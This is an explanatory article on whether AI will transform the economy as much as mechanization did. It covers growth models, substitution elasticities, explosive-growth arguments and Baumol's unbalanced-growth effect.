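# Comparing AI with mechanization: how far the muscle-to-mind analogy goes

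## The argument from muscle to mind

The muscle-to-mind argument is an inference from a single historical case, mechanization, to how much artificial intelligence (AI) will change the economy. From the late eighteenth century, first in Britain, engines and machines took over work that people and animals had done with their muscles. The decades in which mechanization spread, the Industrial Revolution, began a rise in living standards that has continued ever since. AI systems now do work that people do by thinking, such as writing, coding, planning and research. This is cognitive automation. Proponents reason that because an economy depends on thinking at least as much as it ever depended on lifting and hauling, cognitive automation must change the economy at least as much as mechanization did.

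The comparison is almost as old as the electronic computer. In the introduction to *Cybernetics* (1948), the mathematician Norbert Wiener described the first industrial revolution as "the devaluation of the human arm by the competition of machinery". A labourer with a pick and shovel could not live on any wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. Wiener expected the modern revolution to devalue the brain in the same way, "at least in its simpler and more routine decisions". He thought skilled scientists and administrators might survive it, as skilled carpenters and dressmakers had to some degree survived the first one, but a person of middling ability or less would have nothing to sell that anyone would pay for.

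This claim is about wages, not how much more an economy would produce. A steam shovel only slightly cheaper than a gang of diggers would put the whole gang out of work and barely raise output. Wiener also had in mind machines that replaced both brain and arm. His computer was the nervous system of an automatic factory, taking readings from thermometers and photoelectric cells and driving motors. He thought such factories needed only the kind of engineering effort that had gone into radar during the Second World War. Nearly eighty years later, most factories still employ people, which is some reason for caution about the timing of such forecasts, if not about their direction. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a later book for general readers, Wiener returned to the two revolutions and wrote that the machine "plays no favorites between manual labor and white-collar labor".

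In *The Second Machine Age* (2014), excerpted in the Canadian magazine *Policy Options*, MIT researchers Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee argue that computers are doing for mental power what the steam engine did for physical power. They call mental power "at least as important for progress and development" as physical power. Early steam engines turned about 1% of the energy in coal into work, and James Watt more than tripled that share between 1765 and 1776. Steam could then supply more power than any number of workers or horses, and factories and railways followed.

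Theirs is the best-known modern version of the analogy, but it does not claim that a boost to mental power must change history as much as steam did. They wrote that a vast boost of this kind "should be a great boost to humanity", and left open whether it would bend the curve of history as sharply as Watt's engine had. They did think the building blocks were in place for digital technology to matter as much as steam.

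They also noticed that machines in the first age mostly complemented people, while machines now can more often substitute for them, according to WBUR's (2014) account of their book. In *What does the second machine age mean for our jobs?*, however, Brynjolfsson (2014) said it was not clear whether the new machines would complement people or crowd them out. The difference matters because a steam engine still needed somebody to direct it, and made that person's work more productive. If machines take over the directing as well, the precedent no longer applies, and the effect could be larger or smaller than it suggests.

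### Large, at least as large, and faster

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has put the comparison to the widest audience, though not always in the same terms. On 11 December 2025, in *AI Is the Next Industrial Revolution* (Hinton, 2025), he called AI "perhaps, comparable to the Industrial Revolution, but happening on a much faster timescale". Seventeen days later, an interviewer on CNN's *State of the Union* (2025) asked him whether AI's effect on society could match or exceed that of the internet or the Industrial Revolution. Hinton answered that it was "at least like the Industrial Revolution". He said that revolution had made human strength more or less irrelevant, and that AI was going to do the same to intelligence.

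These remarks contain three claims that people often conflate: AI will have a large effect, the effect will be at least as large as that of mechanization, and it will come faster. Brynjolfsson and McAfee claimed little more than the first. Hinton asserted the second on television and qualified it with "perhaps" in print. Someone can accept the first claim without the second, or the second without the third, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others. For example, a survey showing that a billion people use chatbots is evidence of how fast people are adopting AI, but it is little evidence of how large the effect will eventually be.

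Hinton's own confidence drops quickly the further ahead he looks. *‘Godfather of AI’ says billionaires like Elon Musk are right* (Fore, 2026) reports that in November 2025 he told Senator Bernie Sanders that forecasting AI is like driving in fog. He said people can see a year or two ahead, but ten years out "we have no idea what's going to happen". That uncertainty is hard to reconcile with "at least". *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in June 2026 he was warning that AI would soon produce beings much smarter than people. That is a forecast of what machines will be able to do, and it takes further steps to get from there to the size of the economy.

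### How economists measure the effect

Economists measure an economy's size by gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of all final goods and services a country produces in a year. Economic growth is the yearly percentage rise in GDP, adjusted for inflation. Growth compounds, so small differences in the yearly rate become large over time. At 2% a year, a fairly normal rate for a rich country in recent decades, an economy grows by about 35% in 15 years. Doubling in that time takes 4.7% a year, because 1.047^15 is about 2, and growing tenfold takes 16.6% a year.

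The same arithmetic shows why size and speed should be treated separately. A tenfold rise spread over 150 years takes growth of only 1.5% a year. An AI boom that doubled output in 15 years and then stopped would be about three times as fast but much smaller.

A boom that stops has a level effect, meaning that output rises once and stays higher, while growth returns to its old rate. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the rate itself. Suppose an economy grows by 2% a year, and a new technology adds 20% to output over ten years and nothing further after that. Growth runs at 3.9% a year during that decade. If a second technology instead lifts growth permanently from 2% to 3%, it looks weaker for the first ten years. But output under the second technology overtakes output under the first in the nineteenth year, and after fifty years it is 63% above the old path, with the gap still widening.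 A few years of strong growth are therefore not enough to show which kind of effect a technology has.

Growth also has different sources. Suppose that in one year output rises by 3%, capital (buildings, machines and software) rises by 3%, and hours of labour rise by 0.75%. Capital earns a third of all income and labour earns the other two thirds. Weighting each input by its share of income, capital accounts for 1 percentage point of the growth and labour for half a point. The remaining 1.5 points are growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of combined capital and labour. Because TFP growth is whatever capital and labour don't account for, it includes measurement errors as well as the effects of inventions and better organization. A new machine can raise output through both capital and TFP, since it is itself capital and may also let everything around it run better.

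### The premises behind "must"

Neither Wiener, nor Brynjolfsson and McAfee, nor Hinton set the argument out step by step. To get from the history to a "must", though, someone has to assume something like the following:

1. Mechanizing muscle caused the growth of the Industrial Revolution.
2. Thinking is at least as important an input to the economy as muscle was.
3. Replacing an input with machines yields a gain in proportion to that input's importance.
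4. Nothing else limits the gain.

If all four premises hold, automating thought must raise output at least as much as mechanization did. If one fails, that conclusion no longer follows, but AI could still have a large effect, even a larger one than steam had. The premises also need quite different kinds of evidence.

Economic historians can test whether mechanized muscle caused the growth by estimating how much of Britain's growth came from steam and checking whether output grew faster when and where the engines spread. Brynjolfsson and McAfee described the Industrial Revolution as the sum of several nearly simultaneous developments in mechanical engineering, chemistry, metallurgy and other fields, before they singled out steam as the one that started it all. If steam contributed little and most of the growth came from the wider set of inventions, the precedent for replacing muscle is weaker.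 But invention is thinking, so the case for the importance of thinking is stronger, and someone who gave up the first premise could end up more impressed by AI.

There has also been only one Industrial Revolution. In the same introduction in which he compared the arm and the brain, Wiener explained why he doubted that his new science could do much for sociology and economics. He complained that social statistics cover periods too short to teach us much, and that conditions change during those periods. He saw little use in combining statistics on the steel industry from before and after the Bessemer process, which lowered the price of steel in the nineteenth century. His complaint applies just as well to forecasts that use how the economy changed with steam to predict how it will change with AI.

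Whether thinking matters as much as muscle did depends on what "important" means. Economists often start with an input's cost share, its fraction of total spending. Suppose a parcel delivery firm spends $20 of every $100 on planning routes and $80 on driving them, so planning has a cost share of 20%. If AI makes planning five times cheaper, the firm can deliver the same parcels for $84, which is 19% more parcels per dollar. Free planning would raise that gain to 25%, so the fivefold fall in cost already provides most of the benefit that cheaper planning can bring.

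By this measure the premise looks plausible. The relevant comparison is between what a modern economy pays for thinking and what an eighteenth-century economy paid for muscle. A rich country today pays a great deal for thinking, though many jobs combine it with physical work or require being there in person. But people who find the premise obvious often mean that thinking is important in a different sense, because nothing would get done without it. That is true, but it is little evidence that having more thinking would be valuable. A bakery needs water to make bread, for example, but unlimited free water would hardly change how much it bakes.

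Economists capture the difference between being necessary and being worth multiplying with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). It measures how easily more of one input or task makes up for less of another. In the delivery firm, σ is the percentage by which the firm raises its ratio of planning to driving when driving becomes 1% more expensive relative to planning. If every parcel needs a fixed amount of driving whatever the plan, σ is zero, and cheap planning frees the planners for other work but does not let the existing drivers carry any more parcels. If better plans shorten the routes, planning makes up for some of the driving and σ is higher.

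When the value is below 1, both tasks are essential, and a fixed number of drivers limits the firm's deliveries however much planning it buys. Planning also takes a shrinking share of the firm's costs as it gets cheaper. When the value is above 1, enough planning could in principle make up for having no drivers at all. This is hard to picture for parcels, but it is easier to picture one way of heating a house replacing another. At exactly 1, a fixed number of drivers no longer limits deliveries, but with no driving there are still no deliveries.

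The third premise, that gains come in proportion to importance, is strictly true only at that dividing line, where σ is 1. If planning is 20% of costs, every doubling of planning then raises deliveries by about 15%. When σ is below 1, each doubling adds less than the one before. Measurements of how much time AI saves on a task are therefore not enough to test the premise. Testing it requires evidence about σ and about what happened to total output in earlier cases when one kind of work became nearly free.

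Hinton gave an example of such a saving on the One Decision podcast *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025). He described a niece who answers letters for a health service. Each letter used to take her 25 minutes, but with a chatbot drafting it she needed only five. Hinton thought people would happily use five times as much health care for the same effort. With many other things, he said, "there's only so much you can have", so the saving would mean fewer jobs.

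That is an exception to the premise that nothing else limits the gain, and it comes from one of the analogy's most prominent users. The limit here is demand, which need not hold back the whole economy, since people who spend less on one thing can spend more on another. But the gain then depends on how productive that other thing is. Supply can also limit the gain. A power station has to be built before it generates electricity, and some medical questions require trials that take years. One could test the premise by examining how quickly energy, machines and experiments can expand when thinking is abundant, and whether more thinking makes it possible to work around those that can't.

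### Size and leverage

Whether the analogy holds matters for long-term planning. A finance ministry that expects 2% annual growth and gets 16.6% will underestimate the size of the economy in 15 years by a factor of more than seven. Some researchers and philanthropists call AI "transformative" if it changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, or more. This definition specifies only the size of the change, so it does not assume that automating thinking will follow the same course as automating muscle work.

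The size of a technology's effects is not enough to make it a good thing to work on, the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (Garfinkel, 2018). He was speaking at a conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find the most effective ways of doing good. He accepted that the long-run future matters a great deal and that AI would probably be among the most transformative technologies. But he argued that someone trying to improve the distant future also needs leverage, which means there must be something that could go either way and whose outcome will then last in a foreseeably good or bad form. Electricity, steel and the wheel changed the world enormously, but it is hard to say what any individual could have done early on to make them turn out better. Garfinkel's example was an Englishman in 1780 who wants industry to go well for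 people living today, and it is not clear that he could have done much.

The example is a hard case, since hardly anyone in 1780 knew that an industrial revolution was under way, while planners now at least have that precedent. Garfinkel was still fairly optimistic about work on AI safety and governance, partly because there were plausible ways for it to have a lasting effect and partly because he estimated that fewer than a hundred people were then doing it with the very long run in mind.

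## The case for explosive growth

Steam engines and power looms multiplied what a worker could produce, but people still had to run them. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, imagines an economy that keeps adding machines while the number of workers and the level of technology stay the same. Before long every worker is busy running existing machines, and another machine adds very little. Mechanization never made workers plentiful, so labour continued to limit output. People who expect faster growth from AI than from mechanization think it will remove this limit.

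Economists call an input accumulable if an economy can get more of it by investing what it produces. Machines, power stations and computers are accumulable, but labour is not, because doubling a country's output does not double its workforce. An AI system that can do a worker's job would change this, since its owner could copy the software and build more computers to run it. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, argue that this sets AI apart from electricity, cars and computers, which changed daily life without speeding up growth. They don't expect explosive growth from fusion power either, because energy is already accumulable. AI would make labour accumulable, and labour earns most of the income in a modern economy.

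Explosive growth here means that world output in some year exceeds its highest previous level by 30%. The comparison is with the previous peak so that recovery from a disaster doesn't count. Growth of 30% a year is about ten times the recent rate and would double the world economy every 2.6 years.

Higher output once increased the supply of labour, though slowly. In Davidson's account of the last 10,000 years, more ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. Annual growth in world output first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. But from about 1880, people in the leading economies had fewer children as they grew richer, which broke this feedback loop. Output per person in those economies has since grown steadily at about 2% a year. Davidson argues that AI could restore the loop, with higher output funding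 more AI systems instead of supporting more people.

The early figures are rough, and economists disagree about how well models of this kind fit them. A curve that the researcher David Roodman fitted to the long series reaches infinite output by 2047, so it must stop holding before then. The history is still evidence against treating 2% growth as fixed, but the argument for a much higher rate has to rest on the mechanism that would produce it.

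### When capital performs every task

A standard formula for output is Y = A K^α L^(1−α), where K is capital, L is labour and A is the level of technology, which economists measure as total factor productivity (TFP). The exponent α is capital's share of income, about one third. The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of exactly 1.

Suppose people save and invest a fraction s of output, and a fraction δ of capital wears out each year. Capital then grows at the rate sY/K − δ. If labour and technology stay fixed, doubling capital raises output by only 26%, because 2^(1/3) is 1.26, so output per unit of capital falls as capital grows. Growth stops when saving is just enough to replace the capital that wears out. Davidson's idle machines illustrate these diminishing returns.

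With α below 1, lasting growth in output per worker has to come from technology. If technology, A, grows at rate g, output per worker grows at g/(1−α) in the long run, because better technology also leads to more capital. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) uses a model by Joseph Zeira in which α is also the share of tasks that machines perform. With technology improving by 1% a year, growth is 1.5% when machines do a third of the tasks, 2% when they do half and 10% when they do nine tenths. This fits the twentieth century badly, because automation kept advancing while growth and capital's share of income stayed roughly constant. Aghion and colleagues turn to models with weak links partly for that reason.

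If machines perform every task, including physical ones, α is 1 and labour drops out of the formula, leaving Y = AK. Doubling capital then doubles output, because the new machines need no workers to operate them. Capital no longer has diminishing returns, so the economy can grow at sA − δ indefinitely without new inventions.

Aghion and colleagues show that when technology also improves, the growth rate becomes g + sA − δ, which rises as A rises. They call this a Type I explosion, in which growth has no upper limit but output is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. No real economy can do that, so something outside the model must eventually prevent it. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey by Trammell and Korinek (2020), uses the same two labels and finds that standard models also allow AI to raise growth permanently by a limited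 amount, or even to lower it.

Full automation alone does not make growth fast. Suppose a year's output is worth 35% of the capital stock, people save 20% of that output, and 5% of capital wears out each year. Capital accumulation then contributes 2% growth, and technology improving by 1% a year brings the total to 3%. After 70 years, technology has doubled and growth is 10%. Growth can reach 30% soon only if a dollar of capital yields much more output than it does today. That depends on how much it costs to build a machine that can replace a worker.

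Erdil and Besiroglu roughly estimated the cost of an AI worker at about $15,000, using 2023 chip prices and a best guess that the human brain performs 10^15 computing operations a second. They estimate that the average US worker produces around $110,000 a year, so investment in AI workers would pay for itself very quickly. They then used this cost in a model in which technology never improves and labour, human or artificial, receives 70% of income. With a saving rate of 20%, the model gives growth of 30% a year. They also consider a higher estimate, in which the brain does ten times as much computing. That raises the cost of an AI worker to $150,000 and lowers growth to about 6% a year.

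Both growth rates leave out wear. The $15,000 figure assumes chips that last three years, so about a third of the AI workers need replacing every year. Subtracting this lowers 30% growth to roughly 5%. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge this but argue that a saving rate of 40%, which some East Asian countries have reached, would restore explosive growth. They also left out the cost of robots and the effect of huge demand on chip prices. In favor of faster growth, they expected computing to halve in price every two and a half years or so, and better software could reduce the computing each worker needs. The calculation makes 30% growth look possible without new technology, but changing one uncertain input by a factor of ten is enough to change that result.

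Growth of this kind faces a further difficulty because AI workers do not consume what they produce. If the world doubled its human population and its output, nobody would be richer, but the same expansion with AI workers would have to give each person far more goods and services. Without new inventions, these would be more of the same. Erdil and Besiroglu grant that this makes explosive growth significantly harder if AI can't speed up research. They reply that raising the average person to the living standard of a country's wealthiest residents would multiply GDP by orders of magnitude, and needs no new technology if there are enough resources. That seems right for a good deal of consumption, such as bigger houses and more personal service, although houses also need land.

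### Where new technology comes from

Thinking differs from muscle in that it also produces technology. The idea production function describes how:

dA/dt = S^λ A^φ

The left side is the rate at which technology improves, and S is research input, for instance the number of researchers. The exponent λ describes how progress depends on the amount of research input. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, but if it is below 1, they make less than that because they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ describes how existing technology affects further progress. A positive φ means that earlier ideas speed up later ones, and a negative φ means that the easy discoveries are made first and each later one takes more work.

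Dividing both sides by A gives technology's growth rate, S^λ / A^(1−φ). For this rate to stay constant, the numerator and denominator must grow equally fast. If the number of researchers grows only with population, at rate n, the numerator grows at λn. The denominator grows at (1−φ) times the growth rate of technology. Setting these equal gives a steady growth rate of λn/(1−φ).

With λ = 1 and φ = −2, for example, a research workforce growing by 3% a year makes technology grow by 1% a year. Each time technology doubles, keeping up that rate takes eight times as many researchers. These diminishing returns are severe but not far-fetched, because λ/(1−φ) is then one third, close to the 0.32 that Erdil and Besiroglu take for the US economy from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues.

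As long as φ is below 1, growth in this model depends on a growing research workforce. A single jump in the workforce's size speeds up progress only temporarily, so it has a level effect but doesn't change long-run growth. Aghion and colleagues find the same when machines take over some research tasks in a single step and people remain essential for the rest. To raise growth permanently, research input has to keep growing faster than population. AI could make this happen in two ways, with very different requirements.

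### Thinking alone, and capital that does everything

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the simplest version of a scenario in which AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Better algorithms allow more AI researchers to run on the same hardware, and those researchers find still better algorithms. Research input S then rises only in proportion to technology A. With S = A, the growth rate becomes A^(λ+φ−1). It rises over time only if λ + φ > 1, which for φ < 1 is equivalent to λ/(1−φ) > 1.

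With λ = 1 and φ = −2, growth from this thinking-only loop slows over time. When technology doubles, the number of AI researchers also doubles, but it would have to rise eightfold to keep the growth rate constant. The growth rate therefore falls to a quarter of its previous level. The added researchers still help, because the growth rate would have fallen to an eighth with a constant research input.

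Suppose instead that capital performs every task in the economy, and that a fixed share of it does research. Output is AK, so capital grows at the rate sA, ignoring depreciation. Even if technology stood still, capital and research input would keep growing exponentially. That growth eventually overcomes any fixed degree of difficulty in improving technology. Once technology improves, capital and research input both grow faster. Growth therefore accelerates even with λ = 1 and φ = −2, values at which automating thinking alone doesn't produce accelerating growth.

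In this full-automation loop, the economy settles into a pattern where technology doubles each time capital grows sixteenfold. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, because capital is by then growing twice as fast. All the cases in the table start with technology improving by 1% a year and keep λ at 1.

| What supplies the research | φ | Years until technology doubles | Further years until it doubles again |
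|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers, growing 3% a year | −2 | 69 | 69 |
| AI on fixed hardware | −2 | 150 | 600 |
| AI on fixed hardware, easier ideas | 0.5 | 59 | 41 |
| A share of capital that performs all tasks | −2 | 50 | 25 |

In the last row, capital starts out growing by 4% a year and output by 5%. Output growth passes 30% after 83 years, and output becomes infinite after 100. So growth can take a long time to speed up, and how long depends on the starting rate. If capital and technology both began by growing ten times as fast, output would reach both points in a tenth of the time, which is why the cost of an AI worker matters so much.

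Erdil and Besiroglu derive a condition that covers both loops. Let r be λ/(1−φ), and let d be the percentage by which output rises when every input the economy can build rises by 1%. Growth explodes if r + d is greater than 1. If the economy can build none of its inputs and only its ideas improve, d is 0 and r must exceed 1. If it can build all of them, d is 1 and any positive r is enough. With r at 0.32, d must exceed 0.68, so land and other inputs that nobody can make more of could account for almost a third of production without preventing an explosion, at least until they ran out.

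Aghion and colleagues' condition for fully automated research fits the same pattern. In their example, machines do all the research but people still make all the goods, so Y = AL, and output reaches infinity at a finite date if φ is greater than zero. Because they set λ to 1, this is the same as the thinking-only condition that λ/(1−φ) exceeds 1. The example includes investment, but because the number of people making goods is fixed, the output available for building research machines rises only in proportion to technology.

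This result is awkward for the muscle-to-mind argument. Automated thinking produces explosive growth by itself only where ideas are easy enough to find. Where ideas are as hard to find as in the US economy as a whole, it must also lead to machines that can lift, build and repair. It may well do so, but the analogy with steam doesn't show that it will.

### Better returns in AI research

Diminishing returns may be stronger in some fields than in others. Under steady growth, λ/(1−φ) equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research input, so a field's past growth rates indicate how strong its diminishing returns are. The thinking-only loop can therefore explode in a field where technology has improved faster than research input has grown. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by the research organisation Forethought, finds that AI software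 probably meets this condition. It concludes that the first systems able to fully automate AI development could lead to dramatically better ones within months, even on fixed hardware.

This would be an explosion in software quality, but not yet in GDP. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists computing power for experiments and data for training as possible constraints on AI research, and points out that earlier technologies had feedback loops too. For example, better chips have long run better tools for designing chips.

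Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining accelerating progress by itself. The chance rises to about 65% with improvements in chip technology and about 80% with the production of more chips. These figures are judgements rather than measurements, but their order is what the r + d condition predicts, because more chips come from investing output, which meets much weaker diminishing returns than research does.

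Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, built a model that covers cases between software alone and the whole economy. In the model, advances in one of several research fields make research in the others more productive, and higher output funds more research. Growth explodes if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. According to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column in World Commerce Review, this condition means that each dollar spent on running AI must ultimately bring back more than a dollar of output.

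Neither kind of loop has to be strong enough to cause explosive growth by itself. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues automate all software research and only 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and output goes to infinity within six years. That 5% is much less than the full automation behind Y = AK, but the result relies on recent trends in AI continuing far beyond the observed range.

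### Automation that outruns its bottlenecks

The scenarios so far assume that machines perform every task, or every task in some field. If people remain essential for a few tasks and σ is below 1, those tasks are weak links that limit total output, however cheap everything else becomes. Davidson and colleagues find that growth can still explode if automation advances fast enough.

Suppose σ is one half and machines can do nine tenths of all tasks in unlimited amounts. All workers move to the remaining tenth, so each of those tasks gets ten times as many workers, which raises output tenfold. Output rises tenfold again, to a hundred times its original level, because the other nine tenths of the tasks no longer hold the total down. In general, if a fraction f of tasks is left to people, output rises by a factor of f^(−1/(1−σ)), which is 1/f² when σ is one half.

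Erdil and Besiroglu use this calculation to argue that even a level effect could bring explosive growth for a time. A hundredfold rise means growth of just over 30% a year if it takes 17 years, but less than 10% if it takes fifty. They also point out that the result depends heavily on the assumption of unlimited supply. If AI adds only nine times the present input on each task, output can rise at most tenfold, even when AI can do every task. In 2023 they estimated that the world's computing hardware could run perhaps 100 million simulated workers at most, fewer than the number of people employed in the United States.

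The formula also implies that most of the growth comes at the end. Suppose automation takes over 1% of the original tasks each year. In the first five years, the share left to humans falls from 100% to 95%, and output grows by 2% a year. In the five years when that share falls from 10% to 5%, output grows by 32% a year and quadruples. A long period of ordinary growth would therefore be consistent both with a later explosion and with bottlenecks that keep growth ordinary, which makes this part of the case hard to test in advance.

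Whether growth explodes depends largely on whether the last tasks are automated at a steady pace. Aghion and colleagues model a case in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks each year. Growth is then higher but steady, even with a fixed number of researchers. If σ is one half and machines take over 3% of the remaining tasks a year, effective research input rises by about 6% a year, and with φ = −2 technology grows by 2% a year. Growth accelerates only if improving technology speeds up automation.

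Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, works this out for AI research with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed stock of computers. In the model, better AI can perform more of the research tasks and gets more work out of each computer on the tasks it already performs. Both have to improve fast enough, because neither can make up for the other. If AI gets more efficient but takes over no new tasks, the tasks left to humans limit overall progress. If it takes over new tasks without getting more efficient, the same computers have to cover more work.

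In this model, people always keep some tasks, but an explosion is still possible because the human share can shrink quickly enough. Tadepalli estimates that AI is probably taking on new tasks fast enough and that its efficiency gains are close to the threshold. An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. The model leaves out the computing power used for training and experiments, so it tests only whether automated thinking can replace human thinking in AI research.

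All these results assume that the pace of automation keeps following some rule until almost no tasks are left to automate. The last few might be by far the hardest, and they matter most. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, find the same feedback between ideas and automation, but when they set its strength from historical data, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075.

### Automated research or automated work

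People who expect explosive growth disagree about which kind of automation would start it. Some think it would begin with the automation of research. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) note that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year worldwide. They estimate that the total thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the total done by people. AI's growth comes from larger training runs, better algorithms and more computers, whose effects multiply one another. This growth barely affects total research effort while AI does only a small part of the thinking, but once AI does about as much as people do, the total begins to grow at something like the AI rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years, followed by a rapid expansion of industry.

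A century of technological progress could happen in a decade without a self-sustaining feedback loop. If λ = 1 and φ = −2, as before, and technology currently improves by 1% a year, a hundred years at that rate would make it 2.7 times as good. Under the idea production function, achieving the same improvement in ten years would take about 63 times the present research effort throughout. If researchers duplicate one another's work so much that λ is one half, the required effort rises to about 4,000 times the present level. These multiples are large, but AI effort that grew tenfold a year would pass them within a few years of matching human effort.

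Even so, technology that improves 2.7-fold in ten years grows by only about 10% a year on average. That would be extraordinary but well short of explosive growth, and the rest would have to come from the industrial expansion. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect progress to be fastest where reasoning and simulation are enough, as in mathematics and computer science, and slower where research needs long or expensive experiments, as in drug development.

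Erdil, Besiroglu and their colleague Matthew Barnett emphasized ordinary work instead. In a podcast discussion with Erdil, recorded by Epoch AI in 2025, Barnett said that most of the value of AI would come from doing the mental and physical jobs that people already do across the economy, such as extracting resources, manufacturing, organizing workers and routine maintenance. He thought the popular picture of a data centre full of geniuses was misleading, because biological researchers, for example, earn only a small fraction of the income in the economy.

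Erdil similarly argued that mathematics, even if all technology rests on it, is one input to a process with perhaps hundreds of bottlenecks, so automating it would not suddenly produce a flood of inventions. He thought the most economically valuable abilities were ones that nearly everybody has and nobody finds impressive, such as adapting a plan when circumstances change. Barnett's example was assembling flat-pack furniture.

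The argument about pay is weaker than the argument about bottlenecks. A researcher's salary measures what an employer can earn from the research, but most of the benefit of an idea may go to other people. The idea production function assumes such wider benefits, since one improvement in A raises the output of every worker and machine at once. Erdil knew this objection but did not find it plausible that the typical researcher is worth enormously more than their pay suggests, though he gave no figures. The argument about bottlenecks does not depend on salaries. It also agrees with the calculations above, in which growth from thinking alone fades because of diminishing returns, which a fully automated economy overcomes.

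The two views also imply different early signs. If research is automated first, software inside AI laboratories should improve ever faster on the same hardware, perhaps while GDP is still growing normally. If broad automation comes first, AI should earn a large share of what the economy now pays for labour. Erdil said in 2025 that AI companies' revenue had changed his mind more than their models' progress in mathematics and programming. Revenue had grown faster than he predicted, so he moved his forecasts earlier.

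### How confident the proponents are

Few of these authors think explosive growth is assured. Davidson called it "plausible but far from certain". Erdil and Besiroglu report that he gave it a tentative probability of 30% this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Barnett was 70 to 80% sure that cheap AI as good as people at everything would bring growth above 30% a year. Economists in a survey Davidson cites were far more sceptical, and all of them thought it 90% likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. But nobody had asked them to consider advanced AI, and they rated their own expertise on the question at about 6 out of 10.

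Erdil and Besiroglu estimated roughly how likely each of nine objections was to block explosive growth. They rated five as unlikely to do so, meaning a 10 to 33% chance: regulation, scarce inputs such as land and energy, slow automation, AI that is too unreliable to deploy, and official statistics that miss the growth. The other four, which they put at 1 to 10%, were that research is harder than it looks, that people prefer goods and services from other people, that earlier technologies did not speed up growth, and that physics sets limits.

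Even if each objection is unlikely to block explosive growth, together they could make it improbable. If five of the objections each have a 20% chance of blocking it, four others each have a 5% chance, and all are independent, the chance that none of them does is only about 27%. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance higher, at "about as likely as not", which on their scale means between 33 and 66%. They argue that the objections are not independent, because many of them depend on how much a very large number of capable minds can achieve by working in parallel for a long time. If these minds can achieve a great deal, they will find ways around most of the bottlenecks. If they can't, several of the objections could hold at once.

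## The case that unautomated tasks hold growth back

An economy can slow down while part of it improves very quickly. Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, showed this with a model of two sectors, one where output per hour rises every year and one where it stays the same. Baumol was trying to explain the money troubles of American cities, but economists who expect AI to raise growth only slowly rely on much the same reasoning.

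The sectors differ in the role labour plays. Somebody buying an air conditioner doesn't care how many hours of work went into it, so the manufacturer can cut those hours year after year. In other activities the labour is what the customer pays for. Baumol's extreme example was a half-hour performance by a horn quintet, which takes two and a half hours of labour. No audience would welcome a cut in those hours. Teaching is a milder case. A school could save on teachers by doubling its class sizes, but many people judge a school by how small its classes are.

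### Spending drifts to the slow sector

Suppose an economy has 100 workers. At first, half make goods, half look after elderly people, and each produces one unit a year. Output per worker then rises by 3% a year in goods and not at all in care. Labour is the only cost, and wages are the same in both sectors because workers would otherwise move to the better-paid one. Households want goods and care in equal amounts, whatever the prices.

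| Year | Goods per worker | Workers in care | Units of goods, and of care | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 1.5% |
| 23 | 2 | 67 | 67 | 1.0% |
| 47 | 4 | 80 | 80 | 0.6% |
| 94 | 16 | 94 | 94 | 0.2% |

Each time productivity in goods doubles, care becomes twice as expensive relative to goods. Workers have to move into care to keep the amounts equal, and because everybody earns the same wage, care's share of spending equals its share of workers. Output grows at r/(1+m), where r is productivity growth in goods and m is the number of carers for each goods worker. As m rises, growth approaches zero. Output can never more than double, because 100 carers can provide only 100 units of care, even if making goods requires no workers. This is the Baumol effect, in which activities that improve slowly tend to take a growing share of spending and so pull down overall growth. People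 still have more of both goods and care every year.

The result depends on how readily people substitute goods for care. If they want equal amounts of each, the elasticity of substitution, σ, is zero. If households always spent half their income on each, σ would be 1 and no workers would move between sectors. Care would stay at 50 units, goods would keep growing by 3% a year, and overall growth, weighted by spending, would stay at 1.5%. With σ at one half, care would take 80% of spending after 94 years and growth would be 0.6%. Baumol, who covered both extremes, thought retailing and education would absorb more and more of the workforce, while theatres, fine restaurants and stately homes would shrink relative to the rest of the economy or depend on donors.

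Baumol also argued that an activity's technology largely determines whether it belongs to the fast or the slow sector. His own example of retailing suggests caution about such classifications. He put it in the slow sector because selling is a service, despite self-service and supermarkets. But the figures that Jones and Tonetti use show total factor productivity in US retailing growing by 1.7% a year from 1987 to 2017, as fast as in car manufacturing. Baumol did accept that recordings and broadcasts had provided close substitutes for live performance, and that a complete revolution in teaching could change what he had said about class sizes. So a sector that has long been slow may not stay slow, which matters a good deal for forecasts about AI.

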